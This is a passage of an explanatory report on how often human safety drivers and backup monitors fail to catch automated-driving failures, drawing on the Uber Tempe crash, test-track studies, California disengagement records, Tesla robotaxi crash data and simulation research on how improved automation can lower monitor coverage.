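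About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because the automation was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alert on that trip, but the crash alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. The NTSB concluded that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the video. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's video before the crash.

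The Board found that the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to deal with "automation complacency" as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency is when people monitor an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. Uber's group had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its safety manager was also its head of operations and had no background in safety management.

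### Sorting the causes

The clearest shared cause is Uber's safety management. Uber both deployed software that did not allow for pedestrians crossing between junctions and barely monitored the lone operator. It knew about the hazard, since it trained operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber was therefore relying on the operator to cover a known gap in the software.

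The evidence does not support treating darkness as another shared cause. The radar and lidar, which do not need daylight, detected the pedestrian, but the software misjudged her path. People could also see well enough. Four nights later, a police officer driving slowly along the same road saw a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. NTSB noted that the car was leaving a curve, so even an attentive driver might not have looked at that part of the road until 3.9 seconds before impact. But the curve did not prevent the radar from detecting her, so the investigation does not establish that the scene was hard for both channels.

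Automation also affected the operator by encouraging complacency and by giving no warning during the emergency. An alert at the start of the one-second delay might have made the impact less severe, but it would probably have come too late to prevent the crash, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph even under full braking. The lack of a warning did more harm earlier, when the software kept changing its classification for several seconds without alerting the operator.

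Discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions was an independent fault in that it impaired the automation without affecting the operator's attention. Better risk management might still have caught the fault before the car went on public roads, so an analyst could draw an arrow from safety management to it.

The operator's phone use is harder to classify. The Board called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, which makes it an effect of the automation. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees that so many routine runs made a loss of vigilance inevitable, but objects to naming the operator as the probable cause and to the term "complacency", which places the fault in her head. Some people might watch a show during any dull job, however, in which case phone use is at least partly an independent fault. The crash cannot settle this, because investigators would need to know how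 the same people behave when they drive manually or with automation that is new to them. Until then, phone use should appear in the model once, with arrows from trust and oversight and some probability of occurring independently of both.

### What a product of averages leaves out

In the resulting network, a crash occurs only if the automation, the operator and any other layer of protection all fail. A pedestrian away from a marked crossing makes the automation more likely to fail. Whether the operator fails depends on attention and on how much warning and time the automation gives. Attention depends on trust, oversight and whether a second person is present. Safety management affects the software's design, oversight, crew size and the decision to disable the factory braking.

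| Link | In the product of two averages |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian away from a crossing → automation failure | Included in the automation's average |
| Automation's record → trust → inattention | Included only if the supervisor's average comes from people equally used to this automation |
| Automation failure → no warning and little time → supervisor failure | Left out, unless the supervisor's average assumes this type of failure |
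| Safety management → both failures | Left out if the averages combine well-run and badly run test programmes |
| Automation switched on → factory braking off | Left out if the analyst adds the braking as a third, independent layer |

The last link could have caused a large error. The simulated factory braking failed to prevent the collision in 3 of 20 variations, so an analyst might have multiplied the risk by 0.15. With Uber's automation on, the correct factor was 1. (The simulations covered a single scene, so 0.15 is not a general failure probability for the system.)

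Differences in safety management raise the joint failure rate above the product of the separate rates by a more limited amount. Suppose two companies drive equal distances. At the careful one, the automation fails on 0.00002 of miles and the supervisor on 0.001. At the careless one, the figures are 0.00018 and 0.019. The averages are the 0.0001 and 0.01 of the running example, but both channels fail together on 0.0000017 of miles, compared with the product of 0.000001. An analyst who studied either company alone would find no dependence, because its management is the same on every mile. When the miles are split evenly, the joint failure rate can be at most twice the product. A conditional failure probability of 0.3 would therefore need some other cause, such as rare situations in which both channels are very likely to fail.

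A single crash can show that these links exist, but not how strong they are. Tempe is one automation failure that an operator missed, and to estimate the conditional failure probability, an analyst would also have to count similar failures that operators caught, including any on the roughly 50,000 trips Uber's fleet had made on this route. The 34% of time spent looking down also does not represent operators in general, since investigators examined that trip because it ended in a death.

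Failure probabilities borrowed from earlier publications may not fill the gap. In *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) checked the inputs to a published fault tree for automated vehicles. The tree's failure probability for radar came from a 1954 publication, and the source of its lidar and camera values described them as arbitrary.

### Models built for automated driving

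Human reliability researchers have begun to build models of this kind for automated driving. *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis with no supervisor on board. Staff at an operations centre monitor the cars remotely, and a maintenance centre inspects each car before its shift. The analysis divides the work into phases, including inspection, driving, passenger pick-up and incident response, and lists what the car and each centre must do.

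Correa-Jullian and colleagues then use event sequence diagrams to find where remote staff are the barrier that prevents an accident. These diagrams start from one event and branch at each later success or failure, and fault trees break down the failures at those branches. In this fleet, remote staff cannot drive the car, but they can give it a new route or help it reach a safe stop. They depend on data from the car, so a broken sensor or lost connection could impair both the automated driving system and its human backup. An analyst should enter each such failure in the tree as one shared event.

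A second line of work concerns performance-shaping factors, the conditions that make human error more or less likely. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) treat the driver and the automation as a team. Their factors describe the team's members (such as the driver's attention), the driving scenario (such as traffic and warnings), and the team itself (including trust). They plan to combine these factors in a Bayesian network and ran a driving-simulator study to supply some of the data.

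They recruited 72 volunteers and kept valid results from 50, aged 19 to 39. Each person took four drives of about five minutes with simulated Level 3 automation. At a random moment in every drive, the automation began to follow the car ahead too closely. In two of the drives, a message on the screen told the driver to brake once the time to collision fell below five seconds. The other two had no warning, and traffic was light or heavy. After each drive, participants answered three questions about trust, which gave these average scores out of 7:

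| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Participants trusted the automation less when it failed without a warning, and heavy traffic lowered trust only when there was a warning. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the drives to 28% afterwards. Answers to 10 of 12 such questions changed by a statistically significant amount, but two of those changes were negligible in size.

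Correa-Jullian and colleagues acknowledge that a medium-fidelity simulator and a convenience sample limit how far the results apply to real roads. The study also had no comparison group with working automation, so the simulator itself might have caused some of the fall in trust. Participants practised a takeover and then met four failures in about twenty minutes of driving, whereas the Tempe operator had completed dozens of runs before the crash.

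The published results also come only from questionnaires. Correa-Jullian and colleagues leave reaction times and crash rates to future work. The study therefore supports an arrow from automation failures to lower trust, but it gives no probability for the arrow most important to a crash model, which runs from a supervisor's level of trust to a missed failure.

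## Measuring how often supervisors fail when automation fails

To measure the conditional failure probability directly, researchers need to count the automation failures that would have led to a crash without intervention, and how many of those crashes the supervisor did not prevent. Many studies instead measure where drivers look or how quickly they react. In one simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and had less time left before a collision. This delay is evidence that the automation affects the driver, but it does not give the probability that the driver fails to prevent a crash, because a driver who responds late may still stop in time.

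### A staged failure on a test track

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a Swedish test track. All were Volvo employees, but none worked as test drivers or on developing automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a balloon shaped like a stationary car or a filled garbage bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react. The obstacle had also been briefly visible more than ten seconds before the car reached it, but the lead car then hid it again.

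In the first experiment, the car braked automatically two seconds before it would have hit the obstacle. Only one of the 30 drivers had started to steer by then. The other 29 don't count as supervisor failures, because some of them might have acted in the last two seconds.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver, so the 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. All got reminders if they looked away from the road too much, and some also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

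| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |
| All | | | 21 of 76 |

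The conditional failure probability was therefore 21/76, or 0.28. If k is 0.01, the degree of dependence is (0.276 − 0.01)/0.99, or 0.27, which falls between THERP's moderate and high levels. If supervisors in the running example missed the same share of failures, the vehicle would crash about once every 36,000 miles instead of once every million.

With 76 drivers, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 39%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which drivers crashed, not for differences between the test track and a real road.

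The value of k is also an assumption, because no group in the study drove manually. If attentive manual drivers would have hit the obstacle 5% of the time, the degree of dependence would be 0.24 instead of 0.27. The predicted crash rate would not change, since it depends only on the 0.28. But without a manual group, one cannot tell from the count how much of the 0.28 is due to the difficulty of the situation and how much to the automation's influence on the driver.

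The drivers' answers afterwards suggest that this influence was important. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 out of 7, on a scale starting at 1, compared with 3.8 for the others. Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their own inaction. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, cite a further analysis in which 95% of those who crashed said they expected the automation to act.

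Pipkorn and colleagues reanalysed the same 76 drivers, so their paper does not provide a second measurement of the miss rate. They found that only drivers with high trust crashed, and that requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers respond sooner. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed under this requirement had their hands on the wheel in the last 15 seconds.

Victor and colleagues report that drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, but inattention may still have contributed. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. A system that monitors the driver's gaze might therefore prevent some of these crashes, but it would not detect a driver who is looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake.

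In the second experiment, the automation also failed halfway through the drive, when the car slowly drifted into the lane to its left and stayed there for 8 to 18 seconds unless the driver steered back. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing. There was no traffic to hit, but they would have failed as supervisors if a vehicle had been coming. The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 in 16 runs from 15% to 65%, so drivers may have been more or less likely to correct the drift than to avoid the obstacle. The drift also showed these drivers that the car could make mistakes, yet five of the 16 hit the bag 15 minutes later.

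### Disengagement records

Companies that test automated vehicles in California must report every disengagement, in which control passes from the software to the driver after a failure or as a precaution. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, covers the records of 12 manufacturers from September 2014 to November 2016. The manufacturers' 144 vehicles drove 1,116,605 miles in automated mode, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents.

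That is one accident per 127 disengagements, or 0.8%. The denominator includes many occasions on which the automation might not have crashed, so this rate is weak evidence that test drivers miss fewer than 1 automation failure in 100, which would support the k of 0.01 in the running example. Banerjee and colleagues describe takeovers initiated by drivers as cautionary. A driver may take over because they feel uncomfortable, for instance, or want to act well before an accident becomes likely.

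Suppose that 100 automation failures would each cause a crash without intervention, and supervisors prevent 70 of those crashes. They also take over 900 times when the automation would have avoided a crash on its own. The records then contain 970 takeovers without a crash and 30 crashes, so the supervisors appear to miss 3% of failures when they actually miss 30%.

Only a small share of the California disengagements would need to be necessary for the records to agree with the test-track result. If all 42 accidents were missed automation failures, a conditional failure probability of 0.28 would imply about 152 failures in total, or 1 disengagement in 35.

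The ratio also depends heavily on which companies an analyst includes. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch drove 0.4% of the miles but reported 64% of the disengagements, and the data list no accidents for either. Without them, there is one accident per 45 disengagements, or 2.2%. At Waymo, the ratio rose from 2.6% in the first reporting period to 13% in the second, mostly because its disengagements per mile fell to about a quarter of the earlier rate. Its accidents per mile rose by only about a fifth.

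Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that treating disengagements per mile as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, because it encourages companies to improve the number instead of safety. A company could lower its disengagement rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, and some of those delays might cause crashes.

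Records from privately owned cars would have similar problems. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, some users of partial automation described accidentally switching it off by putting too much force on the steering wheel. Others said the car had returned control to them because they had not been paying attention. An analyst who counted every transfer of control as a rescue would credit these inattentive drivers with rescues.

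### Replaying a takeover

Engineers can use simulation to estimate which takeovers were necessary. They load the recorded scene up to the moment the driver took over, then let the same version of the software continue driving while simulated road users respond to the car. They count the takeover as a rescue if the simulated car crashes and otherwise leave it out of the calculation.

In the example with 970 takeovers, a perfect simulation would show that 70 were necessary. Adding the 30 crashes gives 100 automation failures and the correct miss rate of 30%. But even a fairly accurate simulation can give a misleading estimate, because unnecessary takeovers are much more common than necessary ones. If it wrongly classifies 5% of the 900 unnecessary takeovers as necessary, that adds 45 to the failure count and lowers the estimated miss rate to 30/145, or 21%. If it instead classifies half of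 the 70 necessary takeovers as unnecessary, the estimate rises to 30/65, or 46%.

The result depends on how the simulated people behave. For example, a pedestrian may avoid being hit by noticing the car and stepping back. Engineers could check the simulation by replaying scenes in which the driver did not take over, since they know how those ended. This check would be less useful for the most dangerous scenes, because drivers usually take over in them.

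Replay can also show whether an intervention caused a crash. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype whose software had decided to yield to a pedestrian but had not stopped. The test driver took control as a precaution. A car ahead was also yielding, so the driver could do little except brake, and a vehicle that was changing lanes hit the prototype from behind. Engineers would have to replay the scene without the takeover to see whether the prototype would have hit the pedestrian and whether the other vehicle would have hit it anyway. If neither collision would have happened, the crash belongs in the separate term for crashes that interventions cause and does not count as a missed rescue.

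When a supervisor misses an automation failure and no crash follows, the event is harder to identify afterwards. For example, if the car drifts out of its lane, the supervisor does nothing and an oncoming driver swerves, there is no takeover to replay or collision to report. An estimate that leaves out such events understates how often supervisors fail.

### Crashes with safety monitors on board

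Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin provides more recent crash data. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla reported 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026 to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, all with a safety monitor on board. Tesla at first hid the crash descriptions as confidential but later released them.

Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, labels eight of the 17 crashes as caused by third parties, mostly people who ran into a Tesla that had stopped or was barely moving. In seven others, the automated car hit something, and in the remaining two a remote operator was driving. Counting all 17 would therefore greatly overstate how often monitors missed an automation failure.

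Turning these crashes into a rate requires the number of miles the cars drove with monitors. SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* gives about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, based on Tesla's earnings data, and extrapolates to 800,000 by mid-January 2026. By then there had been 14 crashes, a total that CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* also reports.

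All seven contacts that Alvarez attributes to the automation are among those 14. One was with a dog that ran into the road, and another followed a punctured tyre. The other five were with a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, an electrical pole and a curb, all at 18 mph or less. If these five were automation failures that the monitors missed, such failures occurred about once per 160,000 miles.

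That figure estimates how often the automation and the monitor both failed. Like any crash count from a supervised fleet, it cannot give the monitor's conditional failure probability, because the reports do not include successful rescues. The mileage is also uncertain because it is partly extrapolated and covers only paid trips, while several crashes happened with no passenger on board. A monitor may also miss a curb behind the rear wheel more often than a stopped lorry ahead.

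In principle, a company could get around the missing count of rescues by comparing crash rates with and without supervisors. If the automation fails equally often in both groups and supervisors cause no crashes, then

P(S | A) = crash rate with supervisors / crash rate without supervisors

In the running example, a vehicle crashes once per 10,000 miles alone and once per 36,000 miles with a supervisor, so the ratio of supervised to unsupervised crash rates is 0.28.

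This comparison does not give a valid probability for Tesla, which began removing its safety monitors in January 2026. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles without monitors through September, or roughly one per 83,000 miles. The 14 earlier crashes with monitors amount to one per 57,000 miles. Dividing the crash rate with monitors by the rate without them gives about 1.5, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

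Monitors did not necessarily make the cars more dangerous. The two groups differed in software, period and some cities, and many crashes were the fault of other drivers, whom no monitor could have stopped. For a fair comparison, a company would have to randomly assign monitors to cars with the same software on the same routes. This would be ethical only if the cars were already safe enough to drive without a monitor.

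Tesla's more recent mileage totals don't show how many miles its robotaxis drove with monitors. Tesla reports 3.1 million miles with no safety employee on board by 18 October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*. The article also says that the robotaxis injured nobody, but this covers only collisions in which the robotaxi struck first. Tesla later announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was not clear whether this total included supervised driving, so an analyst cannot subtract the first figure from it to find the miles driven with monitors.

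The reports confirm that human intervention can cause crashes. Besides the remote operator who hit a fence in July 2025, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026, after the safety monitor had asked for help with navigation. Motorhead counts five crashes under remote control, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. A stationary car was unlikely to hit a fence or a barricade, so these crashes count as caused by the intervention rather than as failures to prevent a crash.

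### How many failures a claim requires

Suppose a company wants to show that its supervisors miss fewer than 1 automation failure in 100. If the true miss rate were exactly p, the probability of n rescues in a row without a miss would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can claim 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p once this probability falls to 0.05. Hence

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For p = 0.01 this is 299, and in the running example 299 automation failures take about 3 million miles. As Zhao and colleagues explain, confidence in this sense does not mean a 95% probability that the claim is true. It means that if the miss rate were above the limit, a record this good would have at most a 5% chance of occurring.

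| Claimed upper limit on P(S \| A) | Failures needed with no misses | Miles in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 90,000 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 290,000 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 590,000 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 3 million |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 30 million |

A single miss raises the number of automation failures required for the 0.01 claim from 299 to 473, which would take 4.7 million miles to observe. Even supervisors who miss only 1 failure in 200, half the rate the claim allows, have only a 22% chance of rescuing all 299.

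Showing that 0.01 is too optimistic takes far less driving. The probability of two or more misses in the first ten automation failures is only 0.4% if the true miss rate is 0.01, but 85% if it is 0.3. A company could therefore discover a serious problem within about 100,000 miles if it identifies every automation failure.

Dividing the risk between the automation and the supervisor reduces the amount of road testing only if the company can learn about the supervisor in some way other than ordinary road testing, such as by staging failures. If the company drives 3 million miles without a crash, it can claim with 95% confidence that its supervised vehicle crashes less than once per million miles, without estimating the miss rate.

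The company might also need fewer observations if it has good evidence from before the test. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with RAND's estimate that automated vehicles must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million such miles. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

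The same formula works for a supervisor. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the miss rate is at most 0.001 needs 83 rescues without a miss to be 95% confident that it is below 0.01, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 569. Starting with 90% confidence would be hard to justify, because ordinary drivers missed 28% of failures on the test track.

All of these numbers hold only if the failures are independent and typical of those the vehicle will meet, and if the automation's software does not change during the test. Three hundred rescues by five drivers at one familiar junction would give much weaker evidence than one rescue by each of 300 drivers in varied situations.

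### Would trained safety drivers do better?

Professional safety drivers may miss fewer failures than the Volvo employees did. Their job is to expect failures, and companies can select them and train them in evasive manoeuvres. Victor and colleagues deliberately excluded test drivers. Their participants also knew they were on a test track, with two test leaders in the car, one of whom could take over. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. If both would have intervened on a real road, the count falls from 21 to 19 of 76, or 25%.

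The experiment also made supervision easier in some ways. Drivers had to stay attentive for only half an hour, with reminders whenever they looked away too much. In the running example, a supervisor at 70 km/h waits about 230 hours between failures on average, or nearly six working weeks, so trust and boredom have far longer to develop.

Drivers still crashed after classroom training. In the third experiment, 60 drivers were taught that the car did not detect objects on the road and watched a video of a driver having to avoid one. Sixteen of them crashed (27%), compared with five of the 16 drivers (31%) who had only read a manual. The training lasted half an hour, much less than a good test driver receives, so longer training with practice might still help. But to reach a miss rate of 1%, professional drivers would have to fail 28 times less often than the drivers in this study. If they failed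 half as often, the rate would be 14%, close to what THERP predicts for moderate dependence.

The low ratio of accidents to disengagements in California does not show how often supervisors fail when automation fails, because nobody knows how many of those takeovers were necessary. A company could get better evidence by staging unannounced failures on a closed course for its own safety drivers, late in an ordinary shift, with a hidden backup that prevents injury. The tests would need several types of failure, because drivers may handle a drift and an undetected obstacle differently. Recordings of real systems could help make these failures realistic. For the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers recorded how Volkswagen's and Tesla's systems behaved on a winding country road and used the recordings to program a car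 that left its lane in a bend.

Such a test would soon run out of drivers, because a second staged failure would surprise the same driver less. A company that tested 50 drivers once each and saw no misses could claim a conditional failure probability below 0.058 with 95% confidence. That bound would be much lower than the 0.28 from the test track, but almost six times the 0.01 in the running example.

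## How the estimate changes as the automation improves

A measured miss rate describes the supervisors of one version of the automation, and companies update their software often. An update that makes automation failures rarer can also change which failures remain and how closely supervisors watch for them, so the supervisor's conditional failure probability may rise as the automation's failure rate falls.

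### When better automation causes more crashes

Let q now be the probability per mile that the automation fails, and p(q) the supervisor's conditional failure probability with automation that fails at that rate. The crash probability per mile is

R(q) = q × p(q)

Suppose an update lowers q from q₁ to q₂ and p changes from p₁ to p₂. Crashes become more frequent if q₂p₂ > q₁p₁, which rearranges to

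p₂ / p₁ > q₁ / q₂

Improving the automation leads to more crashes if the supervisor's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the automation's failure rate falls. For small changes, the slope of R, dR/dq = p + q × dp/dq, gives the same condition. A lower q means more crashes where this slope is negative, which happens when a 1% fall in q raises p by more than 1%.

For example, q might halve from 0.0001 to 0.00005 while p rises from 0.10 to 0.25. R then rises by a quarter, from 0.00001 to 0.0000125, or from one crash per 100,000 miles to one per 80,000. Neither the change in q nor the change in p would look alarming by itself, since the automation fails half as often and supervisors still prevent a crash in three of every four failures.

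An analyst who keeps the same dependence level or beta factor after the update will not predict this. With p fixed at 0.10, halving q halves the predicted crash rate to one per 200,000 miles. To match the true rate with k = 0.01, the analyst would have to raise the degree of dependence from 0.09 to 0.24.

The harm is limited because p cannot exceed 1, so R cannot exceed q. An update that reduces q by more than a factor of 1/p₁ therefore reduces crashes even if the supervisor stops contributing altogether.

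| p before the update | If q halves, crashes increase once p exceeds | Improvement in q that guarantees fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | more than 100-fold |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | more than 10-fold |
| 0.28 | 0.56 | more than 3.6-fold |
| 0.50 | 1 (impossible) | more than 2-fold |

A small increase in the share of failures that supervisors miss matters most when they miss very few to begin with. If they miss 1 failure in 100 before an update and 3 in 100 afterwards, the rate of missed failures rises by 50% even if the update halves the automation's failure rate. A company would need to observe hundreds of failures to notice that supervisors had become worse at catching them.

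### Koopman and Osyk's five regions

Koopman and Osyk argue that a lower automation failure rate does not necessarily make road testing safer, because the rate and type of failures affect how well a person can supervise. They distinguish five regions:

| Region | Automation | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails dangerously, perhaps every few seconds | Should stop the test, since such a vehicle does not belong on public roads |
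| 2 | Fails moderately often but works, or fails harmlessly, most of the time | Probably stays alert; the main risks are a wrong response and eventual fatigue |
| 3 | Fails infrequently | May lose focus and respond late or wrongly |
| 4 | Fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures | Can be fairly disengaged and still cope, given enough warning |
| 5 | Essentially never fails | Is there in case that expectation is wrong |

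Koopman and Osyk expect the supervisor's failure probability to keep rising from region 1 to region 5. They consider region 3, their "valley of degraded supervision", the most dangerous because the automation still fails often enough to matter but too rarely to keep the supervisor alert. Between regions 2 and 3, they think a company should check supervisors' vigilance more closely and keep training them, even though the maturing software may tempt it to relax supervision.

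The two curves, one for better supervision and one for worse, are hypothetical. They illustrate how the risk might develop, and neither was measured. On the curve for worse supervision, the test vehicle passes through a range of failure rates in which it is less safe than a conventional car with a human driver. A company cannot use the curves to work out the failure rate at which its own vehicle would enter that range.

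Region 3 is also not necessarily the most dangerous, even if supervision deteriorates there. Suppose the automation fails every 10 miles in region 2 and every 1,000 miles in region 3, and supervisors miss 30% of the failures in region 3. Region 3 then has more crashes per mile than region 2 only if supervisors miss fewer than 0.3% of the failures in region 2. An alert test driver might manage that with gentle, familiar failures, but probably not with sudden swerves.

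### A simulated controller with an unchanging monitor

Crashes can increase in this way even when the backup is a computer program. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic, and saved it at five stages of training. They paired each saved controller with the same safety monitor, a separate program that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. The monitor tracked objects ahead and estimated their relative speed using a simulated lidar, which the controller did not use. It did not use machine learning.

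Every controller ran through the same 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 starting points with four traffic settings, and each combination ran with four random seeds. The default setting had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Terrosi and colleagues first had a controller drive each scenario without the monitor until the vehicle crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the controller's recorded actions from the runs that crashed and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of these crashes that it prevented. Because every replayed run had originally crashed, they knew an intervention was necessary, whereas analysts of real disengagements have to guess.

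These are the results in the default setting:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, controller alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42%, a factor of 1.72, but the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57. This means the monitor's miss rate rose from 0.24 to 0.43, a factor of 1.79, so crashes rose by 4% overall. That rise could be chance, since each controller had only 600 runs in each setting, but the fall in coverage is much harder to attribute to chance.

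The rise was larger in heavier traffic. With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 controller crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each had the monitor. Averaged over the four settings, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km, although the controller's own rate fell from 0.60 to 0.42. An analyst who applied the stage 2 coverage to stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, which is 39% too low.

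More training did not always have this effect. From stage 1 to stage 2, coverage barely changed and the average crash rate with the monitor fell by 40%. The stage 1 controller was the worst of the five with or without the monitor, so training as a whole still made the vehicle safer.

Terrosi and colleagues say their experiment proves that the effect can occur but does not show how common it is in real vehicles. Their car was unrealistically dangerous. Even the stage 5 controller, without the monitor, crashed about once every 2.4 km on average. Their monitor could brake only when a crash was already about to happen, so it could not cause one, whereas a real monitor's false alarms might lead to rear-end collisions. They suggest repeating the training several times, with controllers that reach a more mature stage, to find out how likely each pattern is.

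### Different failures, or less attention

The simulated monitor could not become bored or learn to trust the controller. Its coverage fell only because the controller learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent. The same change in the mix of hazards can lower a human supervisor's coverage, but a person may also become less attentive.

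Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, expects this loss of attention to happen feature by feature. In his thought experiment, a driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will probably be ready to brake at every one. If the car has stopped at 999 in a row, Koopman finds it hard to believe that any driver will be ready when it fails to stop at the thousandth. The same driver might still watch closely at motorway exits if the car handles those badly.

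To see how the two mechanisms combine in the running example, suppose that 80 of the 100 automation failures in a million miles happen at stop signs, where the supervisor is alert and misses 5% of them. The supervisor misses 30% of the other 20. An update then removes 50 of the stop-sign failures and changes nothing else.

| Per million miles | Before the update | After, same attention | After, less attention at stop signs |
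|---|---|---|---|
| Failures at stop signs | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of these that the supervisor misses | 5% | 5% | 22% |
| Other failures | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of these that the supervisor misses | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Crashes | 10 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| Conditional failure probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The new mix alone raises the conditional failure probability by 50%, but crashes still fall. Crashes increase only when the supervisor also stops expecting trouble at stop signs.

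In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) show that when the backup's behaviour stays fixed, an improvement to the automation is certain to help only if the new version succeeds in some situations where the old one failed and never fails where the old one succeeded. Their counterexample is a bug fix that removes failures the backup would have caught but introduces another bug that it cannot catch. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the crash rate with the monitor rose between stage 2 and stage 5, so the stage 5 controller must similarly have had some crashes that the stage 2 controller did not.

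When a human supervises the automation, even an update that adds no new failures can increase crashes, as in the last column of the table. Engineers cannot rule this out by testing only the software.

Some of the evidence that attention responds to the automation's record comes from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions. The automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, either stayed constant at a high or low level or alternated between the two every ten minutes. People were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated.

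Because this comparison is between steady and changing reliability, it does not show how much p rises when q falls, but it does suggest that p depends on more than q. Two vehicles that fail equally often could have different values of p if one behaves erratically and the other is dependable almost everywhere. The supervisor's habits may also lag behind the software. A company that measured the miss rate in the first days after an update, when people may still cover the brake at stop signs, could get a lower figure than it would a few months later.

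Researchers in vehicle reliability expect the same direction of change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, think better automation most likely makes drivers less able to take over when needed, because they are less aware of what is happening around them or trust the vehicle more. Strigini also expects drivers to become less effective as a last line of defence over time. These are informed judgements, and neither source estimates the size of the decline.

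The way engineers choose what to fix can increase the share of remaining failures that a human supervisor would miss. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of automatic monitors, describes how companies store camera frames for later labelling and retraining. It recommends using frames that a monitor has flagged as unsafe to improve long-term safety. A company with human supervisors could similarly retrain on the scenes in which they took over, but those scenes mostly contain failures that supervisors already catch.

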